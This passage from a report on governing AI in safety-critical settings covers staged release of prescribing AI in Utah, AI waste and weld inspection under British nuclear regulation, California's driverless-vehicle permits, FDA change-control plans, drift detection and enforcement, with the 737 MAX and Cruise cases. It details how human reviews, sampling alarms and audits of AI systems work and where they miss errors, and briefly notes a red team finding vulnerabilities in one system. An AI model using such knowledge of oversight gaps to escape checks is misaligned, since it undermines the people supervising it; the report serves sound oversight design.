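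| Prescriptions checked each week | Chance of catching an error in a week | Weeks to reach a 95% chance | Weeks if the physician misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30 | 60 |
| 20 | 18% | 15 | 30 |
| 50 | 39% | 6 | 12 |
| 100 | 63% | 3 | 6 |

With a weekly sample of 20, it takes 15 weeks to be 95% sure of catching at least one error. In that time, the AI would issue about 3,000 prescriptions, of which 30 would be wrong. A monthly sample of 10% collects the same amount of evidence, but some of it arrives weeks later. The pilot's review of every side effect is a useful addition because it directs attention to patients who have been harmed, but it won't find patients whose cream doesn't work.

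One error in a sample doesn't establish that the error rate is too high, so the protocol needs a rule for how to respond to errors. For example, the company could return to full checking if at least two prescriptions in a batch of 100 sampled cases are wrong. A batch would trigger this rule about 80% of the time if the true error rate were 3%, and less than 2% of the time if it were 0.2%. The company can return to full checking only if it keeps enough physicians available. Reviewing 200 prescriptions a week at five minutes each takes almost 17 hours.

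### Utah's earlier pilot is still under full review

An earlier Utah pilot gives reason for caution about the figures companies present at the first gate. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. At launch, the company said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). After five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, a rate that would fail the acne pilot's test. The 99% and 91% figures measure different things, and the 91% comes from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians.

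The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, states that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's own analyses rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its AI and physicians disagreed. An outside team that attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the pilot's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. A medical practitioner still had to authorise every request. A later Fierce Healthcare account also described the pilot as being in its first phase.

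According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, that phase ends for each class of drug once physicians have reviewed its first 250 renewals. After that, they check a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is a good idea, because a clean record with blood-pressure tablets is little evidence of how the system will handle antidepressants. But the state also needs a limit on how many disagreements it will accept, because at 91% agreement a class would reach 250 renewals with more than 20 of them.

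Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that complex or conflicting cases must go to a physician and that patients and pharmacists can ask for human review. These safeguards help when someone recognises that a case is difficult, but they help less when a renewal looks routine and is wrong. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to the staging because physicians review an initial subset and human review then becomes episodic. That is a fair description of sampling, but whether it justifies keeping full review depends on how much harm an error could do and how quickly the sample would reveal it.

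### Sludge and waste sorting in Britain

The two waste proposals in the British nuclear sandbox have not reached live use, but they show how the choice of stages depends on what people can still check. In the sludge proposal, the AI estimates how runny the sludge is, and qualified staff use the estimate as advice when deciding how far to fill a storage container. The developers will probably train the model on a test rig, using materials with known properties, so it may not be used on real sludge until it is on site. Shadow running would be valuable because staff could compare the AI's estimates with laboratory measurements of some batches. Staff could then begin by filling containers less than the AI suggests and reduce that margin as its estimates prove accurate.

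The sorting proposal, in which the AI picks out intermediate-level waste from less radioactive waste, is harder to release in stages. The AI detects only about 80% of the items so far, and the gamma detector checks only the items the AI picks. ONR reports that the aim is to sort more waste while keeping the accuracy of the manual process. In a cautious first stage, the AI would pick items and people would search everything it left behind.

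Whether that is safer than people working alone depends on how carefully people search. Suppose people alone would overlook 10 of 1,000 intermediate-level items, and the AI overlooks 200. People must then find at least 95% of those 200 to match the old result. If they relax because the AI has already checked the items and find only 90%, 20 items end up in the wrong category, twice as many as before. The remaining items are also likely to be the hardest to see.

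ONR advises operators to start with stricter controls where they are very unsure how reliable the AI is, then reduce or remove controls that experience shows to be unnecessarily burdensome. It suggests using early operation to measure how many items the AI wrongly picks and how many it misses. Operators can count the missed items only by searching what the AI did not pick. If they stop that search entirely, they can no longer tell whether stopping was justified, so some sampling has to continue.

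ONR also recommends considering from the start whether the facility is flexible enough for later changes. Those changes could reduce the AI's role as well as expand it. For example, a sorting hall built without room for manual work could not return to it if the system performed badly for a month.

### California limits exposure instead

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues three permits for automated vehicles. The first requires a trained test driver in the vehicle, ready to take over. The second allows tests with nobody at the wheel if the manufacturer keeps a communication link to a remote operator and gives the emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicle. The third allows deployment, meaning use by the public outside a test programme. Companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

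Like a physician who approves each prescription, the test driver checks the system's decisions, but has only a second or two to do so. The next stage can't rely on checking decisions afterwards and correcting mistakes, because a collision can't be undone. California therefore controls where and in what conditions the vehicles drive. A deployment permit covers a stated operational design domain, and a manufacturer that wants to add motorways or fog must ask the department again.

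In April 2025, the department proposed a revision that would require manufacturers to drive at least 50,000 test miles with ordinary vehicles, or 500,000 with heavy trucks, before applying for the next permit. The older rules excluded heavy trucks. The department revised the draft that December, so applicants will need to check the regulation in force for the exact terms.

Testing over these distances can reveal gross faults but can't show that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver. A vehicle that has driven 50,000 miles without a serious crash could still have a true rate of one in about 17,000 miles, whereas on American roads there is roughly one death per 80 million miles. This stage provides useful evidence about more frequent events, such as near misses and times when a test driver had to take over.

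The proposal is stronger on scaling back a release. It would let the department restrict a fleet's size, its speed or where it operates. A regulator whose main sanction is suspending a permit, as California did with Cruise in 2023, may hesitate to use it on modest evidence, but it can impose a lower speed limit much earlier.

### How staged release goes wrong

Reviewers may stop paying attention. At a 1% error rate, a physician sees about 99 good prescriptions for each bad one, and approving becomes a habit. ONR lists attention and fatigue among the difficulties of human oversight, and Adelard counts overreliance as a separate risk factor. Inattention also makes the exit condition unreliable, because a physician who approves everything produces 100% agreement. Careless review therefore lets the AI qualify sooner for less review.

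A second reviewer helps only if the two judge separately. If each independently misses 20% of errors, together they miss 4%, but if both see the AI's recommendation first, they may accept the same plausible mistake. Some physicians should therefore write their own prescription before seeing the AI's. The company can also plant known errors in the queue, with a block that keeps them from reaching patients. If reviewers catch 36 of 40, their detection rate is about 90%, and the company can adjust its estimate of the AI's error rate to account for the errors they miss. If they catch only 20, their agreement with the AI is very weak evidence that its recommendations are correct.

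Early cases may also be easier than later ones. Suppose an AI is wrong in 0.2% of simple cases and 10% of difficult ones. If 2% of the first 500 patients are difficult cases, the overall error rate is about 0.4%, and there is a 67% chance of seeing no errors in the first 100 patients. If the company then advertises widely and the share of difficult cases rises to 10%, the error rate roughly triples to 1.2%, with no change to the model. Approvers can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of difficult cases at each stage and by returning to fuller checking when the mix of cases changes. Retraining raises a similar problem, because the earlier record belongs to a different model.

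Finally, a project may relax its checks because a date has arrived. Minimum periods, such as the acne pilot's four and eight weeks, are useful because some side effects take weeks to appear. Deadlines instead create pressure to move on early. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) gave Doctronic a twelve-month term that began when the parties signed, so any delay before launch used up part of it. If the AI spends the whole term under full review, the company gets no evidence about unsupervised use, and the state misses most of its measures of benefit, which are scheduled for later phases. Both therefore have a reason to end full review early. Nolla's agreement is better because its twelve months began only when the product became available to patients, and it provides for extensions. If the evidence is late, the state should extend the current stage.

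## Checking adherence and controlling changes after approval

An approval covers a particular system used in a particular way, as the approver understood both when making the decision. Afterwards, someone has to keep checking that the operator is using the system as approved and that the system is still the one the approver examined. Suppose a site has approval for the weld-inspection model. If radiographers stop reviewing the images that the model has cleared, the operator has departed from the approval. If developers retrain the model, the system has changed. A new X-ray source also changes the system in effect, even if the model stays the same.

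### What adherence checks can show

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration audit | The installed weights, software and settings match the approved versions | Whether the model still performs well on today's inputs |
| Inspection against the conditions of approval | Staffing, training and procedures during the visit | What happens on other days |
| Review of logs | What the system did and how people responded, over the whole period | Whether an output was right, unless someone finds the true answer |
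| Incident reports | Failures that someone noticed and reported | Errors that look like normal results |
| Tests of human oversight | Whether staff catch wrong outputs and can take over | How staff behave when they don't expect a test |

A configuration audit is the cheapest of these checks and gives the clearest result. The auditor repeats the checksum comparison made at integration and should check settings as well as model weights. For example, an operator who raises the score threshold for flagging welds, to reduce the radiographers' workload, lowers the detection rate without changing the model.

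If a supplier maintains the model, the auditor can see only what the contract allows. ONR expects supply contracts to support secure and traceable updates, and warns that vendors may object on intellectual property grounds when a customer asks for evidence. The dutyholder remains legally accountable, so it should negotiate access before signing the contract. EASA suggests that aviation authorities consider early what documents, test evidence and audit access they need, and which of these they can review without outside help.

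Inspections cover very little of a site's working time. If staff break a condition on one shift in ten and an inspector visits four random shifts a year, the chance of seeing at least one breach is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Logs cover every shift and can show, for example, that a radiographer opened all 28 flagged images but spent only four seconds on each.

Recorded data serve three purposes in EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it: monitoring safe use, supporting the applicant's continuing safety assessment, and investigating accidents. Accident investigation needs the most detail. For example, if the log of a model that checks images for cracks holds only the word "cleared", an investigator can prove that the model ran but can't find out why it missed a crack. The operator therefore also has to keep the input image and the model version.

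Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention, but not whether they could do the job without the AI. ONR wants safety cases to cover how reliance on AI affects staff skills over the long term, especially where people would have to step in if the AI became unavailable. A dutyholder can test those skills by switching the AI off for a planned shift and measuring how quickly and accurately staff work without it.

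### Why incident reports miss gradual failure

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by August 2024. They searched the FDA's adverse event database and safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, including eight of the 16 that appeared in both sources, so reports were a useful warning when they existed. Their absence gave much weaker reassurance, because 22 of the recalled devices had no matching report in either source.

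One reason is that a slow decline produces no single event to report. If a model's detection rate falls from 95% to 85%, each extra missed case looks like an ordinary miss. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after approval, points out that the FDA's database cannot capture gradual degradation because it does not count as a reportable event.

The reports also support checking operators, not only products. Usage problems, which include failing to use the software as the manufacturer expected, were the most common category, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices.

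### How much to prove again after a planned change

Retraining, new hardware and new uses are planned changes, so someone can assess them before they happen. ONR concluded from its sandbox that not every change requires full revalidation. It recommends a proportionate impact assessment, which considers whether a change affects the system's inputs, data quality, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. EASA takes a similar position on hardware. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, any change to the platform that runs the model, or to the development environment, requires an impact analysis to determine which assurance objectives the applicant must reassess.

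Neither regulator sets out a full procedure, but one that satisfies both could work as follows:

1. List every difference from the approved system, including differences in data, equipment, settings and the work people do.
2. For each difference, mark the claims in the safety case and the test results that relied on the old arrangement.
3. If the weights and inputs are unchanged, run the full test set on the new version. If every output matches within the approved tolerance, the evidence about the model's accuracy still stands.
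4. If the weights have changed, repeat all the tests of the model, using test data that the developers have not already seen.
5. If people will rely on the model more, or use it for something else, reopen the safety case and return to the gate for wider use.
6. Have someone outside the project confirm the assessment before the change goes live.

The table applies this to the weld model.

| Change | Evidence that may still stand | Evidence to produce again |
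|---|---|---|
| Faster processor, same weights | Data records, accuracy of the trained model | Matching outputs, timing, conformity inspection |
| New X-ray source | Software tests, most of the hazard analysis | Data coverage, detection and false alarms on images from the new source |
| Retraining on recent welds | Requirements, hardware tests | All model tests, integration tests |
| Fewer human reviews | Model's measured accuracy | Safety argument for relying on the model more |

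The third step is the easiest to abuse. A team that wants to avoid retesting may compare outputs on a few hundred easy images and find no difference. The comparison should use the whole test set, plus extra images near the flagging threshold, where a tiny numerical difference is most likely to change whether an image is flagged.

### Moving an approved model to a new use

The weld proposal came from two companies, one that builds submarine reactors and one that is building a power station. If one company's model won approval, the other would want to use it too. That would still require the fresh assessment ONR expects for a new application, even if the function and the performance target were the same.

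One reason is that defects may be rarer at the new site. Suppose that at the first site, 10 welds in every 1,000 have actionable defects. The model finds nine of them and wrongly flags 19 sound welds, so about one flag in three is real. At a site where only one weld in 1,000 is defective, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make only about one flag in 22 real. Nearly all the flags the radiographer reviewed would be false alarms, and the radiographer might dismiss the real one too.

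The second company can reuse the development records, the software tests and the lessons about how staff work with the tool, but it can't rely on the detection rate until it has tested the model on its own welds. That means collecting its own sample of defects, which could be the slowest part of the transfer if defects are rare.

### The FDA's plan for approving changes in advance

Medical device makers in the United States generally need a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its model every year could need a review every year. US law therefore lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes specified in the plan without a new application, provided it follows the plan's method.

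FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software or people will carry it out, and whether it will reach every device or only some sites.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update and inform users.
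- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will control the risks.

The FDA considers three kinds of change suitable. A company may retrain on new data of the same type to improve measured performance, let the device accept new inputs, such as images from another maker's scanner, or, within limits, adapt the device to a particular group of the patients it already serves. The device must keep its intended use, and the FDA prefers a small number of specific changes that the company can test.

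One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. After retraining, the company finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins. It can't add that claim without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, a company makes a change listed in its plan but needs a new application because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised.

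Under the guidance, a company that doesn't or can't follow the plan loses the plan's protection, and generally can't lawfully sell the device across state lines. Changing the plan itself usually requires another FDA review. If an updated model fails its criteria, the company must record the failure and not release the update. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Reviewers should look closely at how often a company uses this exception, because repeated tests make it more likely that a model will pass by chance.

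The FDA also recommends comparing each update with both the previous version and the original device. Suppose a plan allowed each version to detect one percentage point fewer cases than the last. Five updates could then lower detection from 95% to 90% without any update failing. If the same limit applied to comparison with the original, the second update would fail because it would be two points below the original.

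The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

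The EU AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification needs a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it during the initial assessment. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be. The EU's medical device rules have no equivalent yet, though a proposed reform would add one, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*.

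### Who uses change plans, and what recalls add

Few companies have used the FDA's change plan option. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a change plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Later research, reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, also found that most manufacturers were not using change plans, which the researchers called a "missed opportunity". This may be partly because a company has to foresee its changes when it applies, which makers of novel devices often can't do.

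Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease from scans, shows that a plan can work. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update that the software's maker carried out under a plan the FDA had authorised with the original device. The conditions were strict enough that an update could fail. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The company also compared results for subgroups of patients with those of the previous version.

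Recall records suggest that the first approval is often weaker than the controls that follow it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records and found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices. Of these events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 events. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without reported clinical validation.

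Ren and colleagues found a weaker link. In their data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that a typical device's risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Recalls are an imperfect sign of a bad device, because a company that monitors its products carefully will find more faults. Neither analysis compared devices with and without change plans, so they can't show whether the plans make updates safer. Both support close monitoring in the first year, whether or not the manufacturer intends to change the device.

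### How long drift can go unnoticed

Drift is a change in operating data or conditions that makes a model perform differently than it did at approval. Because nobody decides to make this change, it doesn't trigger a change procedure. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* describes a study of 143,049 hospital patients in Toronto, in which Subasri and colleagues traced harmful shifts to causes that included patient demographics, where patients were admitted from, and how laboratories had set up their tests. A weld model could drift because an X-ray tube ages or welders adopt a new method.

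Suppose the weld model examines 1,000 images a week at the first site described above. It misses one of the ten defects and wrongly flags 19 sound welds, so its overall error rate is 2%. Each week, radiographers assess 200 random images without seeing the AI's answers, and should find about four errors. Five or six will often turn up by chance, so the alarm limit has to be higher. If the limit is nine, a model that hasn't drifted will set off the alarm in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. The table shows how quickly the same limit would detect a real shift.

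| True error rate after the shift | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm | Wait for a 95% chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15% | 7 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 4% | 41% | 2.5 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 6% | 85% | 1.2 weeks | 2 weeks |

A doubling of the error rate therefore goes unnoticed for two or three weeks on average, and a smaller increase can go unnoticed for months. Lowering the limit to seven would cut the average detection time at a 4% error rate to about a week and a half, but it would produce a false alarm about every nine weeks, and staff might learn to ignore the alarms. If the true answer comes from a second inspection three weeks later, detection takes three weeks longer in every case.

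The overall error rate can also hide a rise in missed defects, the most dangerous kind of drift. If the model starts to miss three of the ten defects each week instead of one, while its false alarms stay the same, its detection rate falls from 90% to 70% but its overall error rate rises only from 2% to 2.2%. Each weekly sample then has about a 3% chance of triggering an alarm, so the average wait is 29 weeks. By then the model will have missed almost 60 more defects than at its approved rate, and the samples will have caught only about a fifth of them. Counting flags would not help either, because the weekly total would fall only from 28 to 26.

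Missed defects therefore need their own check. The site could keep a set of welds with known defects and X-ray a random 50 of them each month on its current equipment. If an alarm sounds when the model misses 11 or more, a model that still detects 90% would trigger it about 1% of the time, and one that detects 70% would trigger it about 92% of the time. This would quickly reveal a failing X-ray tube, but not a new type of defect that isn't in the set. Automatic checks of image properties such as brightness and contrast can raise a warning the same day, but they can't show whether accuracy has fallen.

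Engineers should keep the alarm limit based on the model's performance at approval. If they recalculate "normal" from recent results, a slow decline will be counted as normal. When an alarm sounds, the site should return to full human checking and look for the cause before anyone retrains the model. If the X-ray tube is failing, for example, the site should replace it, because retraining would only fit the model to poor images.

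### Frozen models and learning ones

A model that kept learning in service could adapt to some drift. In the Toronto study, retraining in response to detected drift restored the model's performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. Aviation regulators nevertheless limit their first approvals to frozen models. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA calls these "learned" AI, as opposed to "learning" AI, which continues to adapt.

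As in aviation, medical device manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*. The two industries differ mainly in how the next version reaches users. An aircraft manufacturer must establish with the regulator how a change affects the approval, whereas a device maker with an authorised change plan can release the new version without another FDA review. The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates, including continuous ones, and suggests that companies set firm limits on how far such updates can go.

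Aviation's caution is justified where failures are severe, because if a model's weights change every night, nobody has tested the version running the next morning. Learning in service can also reinforce a model's own mistakes. Suppose the weld model learned from its daily work and treated every image it cleared as a sound weld unless a radiographer corrected it. It misses one defect a week, and the radiographers' sample catches a fifth of those, so over a year it would learn from about 42 defective welds labelled as sound.

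Developers can get much of the benefit of continuous learning without letting the approved model change while in use. They can train a copy in the background, test it, and release it as a new frozen version. They should keep the old version ready in case the site needs to return to it. Continuous learning is easier to defend when the model's predictions can soon be checked against results that don't depend on the model. A prediction of a tank's temperature ten minutes ahead can be checked ten minutes later, but a weld that the AI wrongly cleared may not leak for years.

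## Enforcing a gate, and how gates have failed

An approval gate is binding only if ignoring it would be worse for the developer than waiting. In Britain, a nuclear licensee commits a crime if it starts a reactor without a consent that ONR has required. Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, if a licence condition is breached, the licensee is guilty of an offence, and so is anyone with duties on the site who committed the breach. In England and Wales, the maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both.

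This penalty applies to hold points that rest on ONR's primary powers, but proceeding past a derived hold point without ONR's release is not in itself an offence. If a site connects a waste-sorting model to its live controls before ONR has emailed its release, ONR can use a primary power to direct the site to halt the modification, and continuing after that would be an offence. The site may already have broken the law by connecting the model early, because its licence requires it to implement its own arrangements as well as write them.

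### From advice to prosecution

Most enforcement starts with advice. ONR's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* guides inspectors on when to go further. An enforcement letter names the legal duty and the date by which ONR expects compliance. Ignoring the letter is not an offence, but it makes stronger action likely. An improvement notice orders the dutyholder to correct a breach by a set date, and a prohibition notice stops an activity that risks serious personal injury. Failing to comply with either notice can lead to prosecution. In an emergency, inspectors usually tell people to stop, and serve a prohibition notice if that doesn't work.

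A dutyholder can appeal to an employment tribunal against an improvement notice or a prohibition notice. An appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides, but a prohibition notice stays in force. An improvement notice is therefore unsuitable if an AI component could injure someone during the appeal.

According to ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), the licence also lets ONR direct a licensee to halt construction, a modification or an experiment, or to shut down any plant, operation or process. The licensee then needs ONR's consent to restart. ONR can halt changes to the licensee's organisation too. That power could matter for AI, because a site might keep its approved weld-inspection model unchanged but dismiss the radiographers who check it.

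As a last resort, ONR can revoke the licence at any time. Because revocation leaves any radioactive material in place, the former licensee stays responsible for the site, and ONR can still direct the former licensee to prevent injury or damage.

Enforcement can begin long before a site poses any nuclear hazard. After an inspection in December 2025, ONR served a fire enforcement notice on five organisations at the Hinkley Point C construction site. Nuclear Engineering International's *Hinkley faces fire safety action* reports that one building had too few emergency exits for the people working there, no adequate fire risk assessment, and combustible material piled in a staircase.

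ONR's enforcement model doesn't cover refusals to release a hold point. A licensee that is still asking for permission hasn't started the activity, so the proposal can't yet have put anyone at risk. The burden of proof also differs, because the licensee has to satisfy ONR that the activity is safe before release, while an inspector has to conclude that there is a breach or a danger before serving a notice. Withholding an approval is easier than withdrawing one, so a reviewer with serious doubts should raise them before release.

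The table compares the main responses with their equivalents elsewhere.

| Response | British nuclear sites | Aviation | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Regulatory advice, then an enforcement letter | Advice or a warning letter | Guidance from the national authority |
| Refusal | ONR withholds consent or agreement | Regulator withholds the certificate | Outside assessor, where there is one, withholds the certificate |
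| Order to correct or halt | Improvement or prohibition notice, or a direction to halt work | Airworthiness directive | Order to correct the system by a deadline |
| Suspension | Direction to shut down, with no restart without consent | Grounding of a fleet, or suspension of a certificate | Restriction or ban on sale, or suspension of a certificate |
| Withdrawal | Revocation of the licence | Revocation of a certificate | Withdrawal from the market, or recall |
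| Punishment | Prosecution of the company or individuals | Fines, and prosecution in serious cases | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches |

In aviation, a regulator can act against one supplier or a whole fleet. In October 2019, the FAA revoked the certificate of the Florida repair station that had rebuilt a faulty sensor from a Boeing that crashed. At EASA's request, the European Commission can fine the holder of an EASA certificate up to 4% of its annual turnover.

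The AI Act relies more on enforcement after a system is sold. For many of the high-risk uses in Annex III, the company carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outside body can refuse approval. National authorities can later order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. A large company that gives them misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. These fines don't apply to AI in aircraft, where aviation law governs enforcement.

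### Why unclear standards weaken enforcement

ONR's inspectors judge the seriousness of a shortfall by its possible consequences and the state of the controls. Where someone could die, the risk is "substantial" if controls are weakened and "extreme" if they are absent or inadequate. ONR also expects stronger action when a dutyholder has ignored a well-known standard than when little guidance exists.

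That is fair to dutyholders, but it makes early AI projects harder to police. There is no long-established rule on how often to check a weld model for drift, so a site that checks once a year instead of once a week might get only advice. This is another reason to list the checking interval, the alarm limit and the required human checks in the document that releases the hold point. An inspector who finds a breach can then cite a specific condition instead of arguing about good practice.

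Follow-up matters as much as the first response. In November 2023, four of the eight gas circulators that cool a reactor at Torness in Scotland initially failed to run as expected after a planned shutdown. The other four provided enough cooling. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026) records that the corrective actions from a similar event earlier that year were late. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now have to track each enforcement letter as an open issue. A company's promise to retrain a model or replace a sensor needs the same attention.

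### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, affected how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS was conventional software with rules written by engineers, not AI that learned from data. Its review is still relevant to AI approvals because it failed for reasons that had little to do with how Boeing made the software.

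Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns that airline pilots seldom make. It then extended MCAS to low speeds, where the system had to move the horizontal stabiliser, the surface that tilts the nose up or down, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that the hazard assessment had not been consistently updated to reflect changes in the function, as it should have been. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), describes documents so fragmented that none of those submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function.

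This was dangerous for two reasons. MCAS acted on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. Boeing also assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would immediately counteract any unwanted nose-down force. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff in 2020, found that Boeing had evidence against this assumption. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator, compared with the response time of about four seconds assumed in the guidance.

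The FAA might have challenged the assumption if the right people had known about it, but the agency had delegated much of the approval to Boeing employees authorised to make findings on its behalf. The FAA office that supervised them also had its own certification work to do, and it had too few specialists. Some of its engineers had little experience of key technical parts of the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals independently. The review also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

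Another FAA group, which decided what training pilots needed, was not fully aware of MCAS either, because someone had removed the description of the system from the draft operating manual during certification. Most pilots therefore didn't know the system they were supposed to counteract existed.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log. The next day, the same aircraft took off with a different crew, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

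Between the crashes, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for dealing with the fault, when it could have grounded the MAX. The procedure again relied on pilots responding quickly. In an internal analysis in December 2018, the FAA estimated that as many as 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet without a fix. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after China, the EU and Canada had already acted.

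The two investigations disagree about how much blame to assign. The House staff accused Boeing of concealment and the FAA of being captured by the company it regulated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members included FAA staff who had not worked on the aircraft, avoided such language and argued that the extent of delegation need not compromise safety if oversight is adequate. That seems right in general, because no regulator could check every part of an airliner. But the FAA had delegated the work without knowing enough to tell which parts it should have kept.

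Boeing had not skipped the approval process. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told Good Morning America that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe". An AI component could also pass its gates and still be unsafe. If a model is first used only for advice and later given control of a valve, a reviewer should check that the hazard assessment is newer than the change, and that someone has tested how quickly operators respond when the model is wrong.

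### What changed after the crashes

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of airliners must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings about a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour on which the feature relies. It also approves the individual manufacturer employees who will act on its behalf, and the law forbids their managers from interfering with that work.

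These rules closely match the failures, but they are less certain to catch an assumption that the manufacturer and the FAA share, such as the one about the pilots' reaction time. To catch that, somebody has to run the simulator test with ordinary crews who don't know what is coming.

Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it compared both sensors, and the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in the United States in November 2020. An advisory board had checked the redesign in a simulator and by reviewing the data. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) found the redesign compliant and safe, on condition that Boeing and the FAA completed a list of actions. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to defer prosecution for conspiring to defraud the FAA. Of that, $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest went to airlines.

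### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco that relied on machine learning. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a side collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

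Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said the video it saw ended when the vehicle first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging later from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. None of the Cruise staff at the meeting mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

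On 24 October, the department suspended the permits that allowed Cruise to carry the public and to test without a driver. Its main grounds were that the vehicles were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but it soon stopped all driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change their software, and its chief executive resigned.

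The financial penalties came later and were small:

- $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission, for misleading it about the collision;
- $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, for incomplete crash reports;
- a $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

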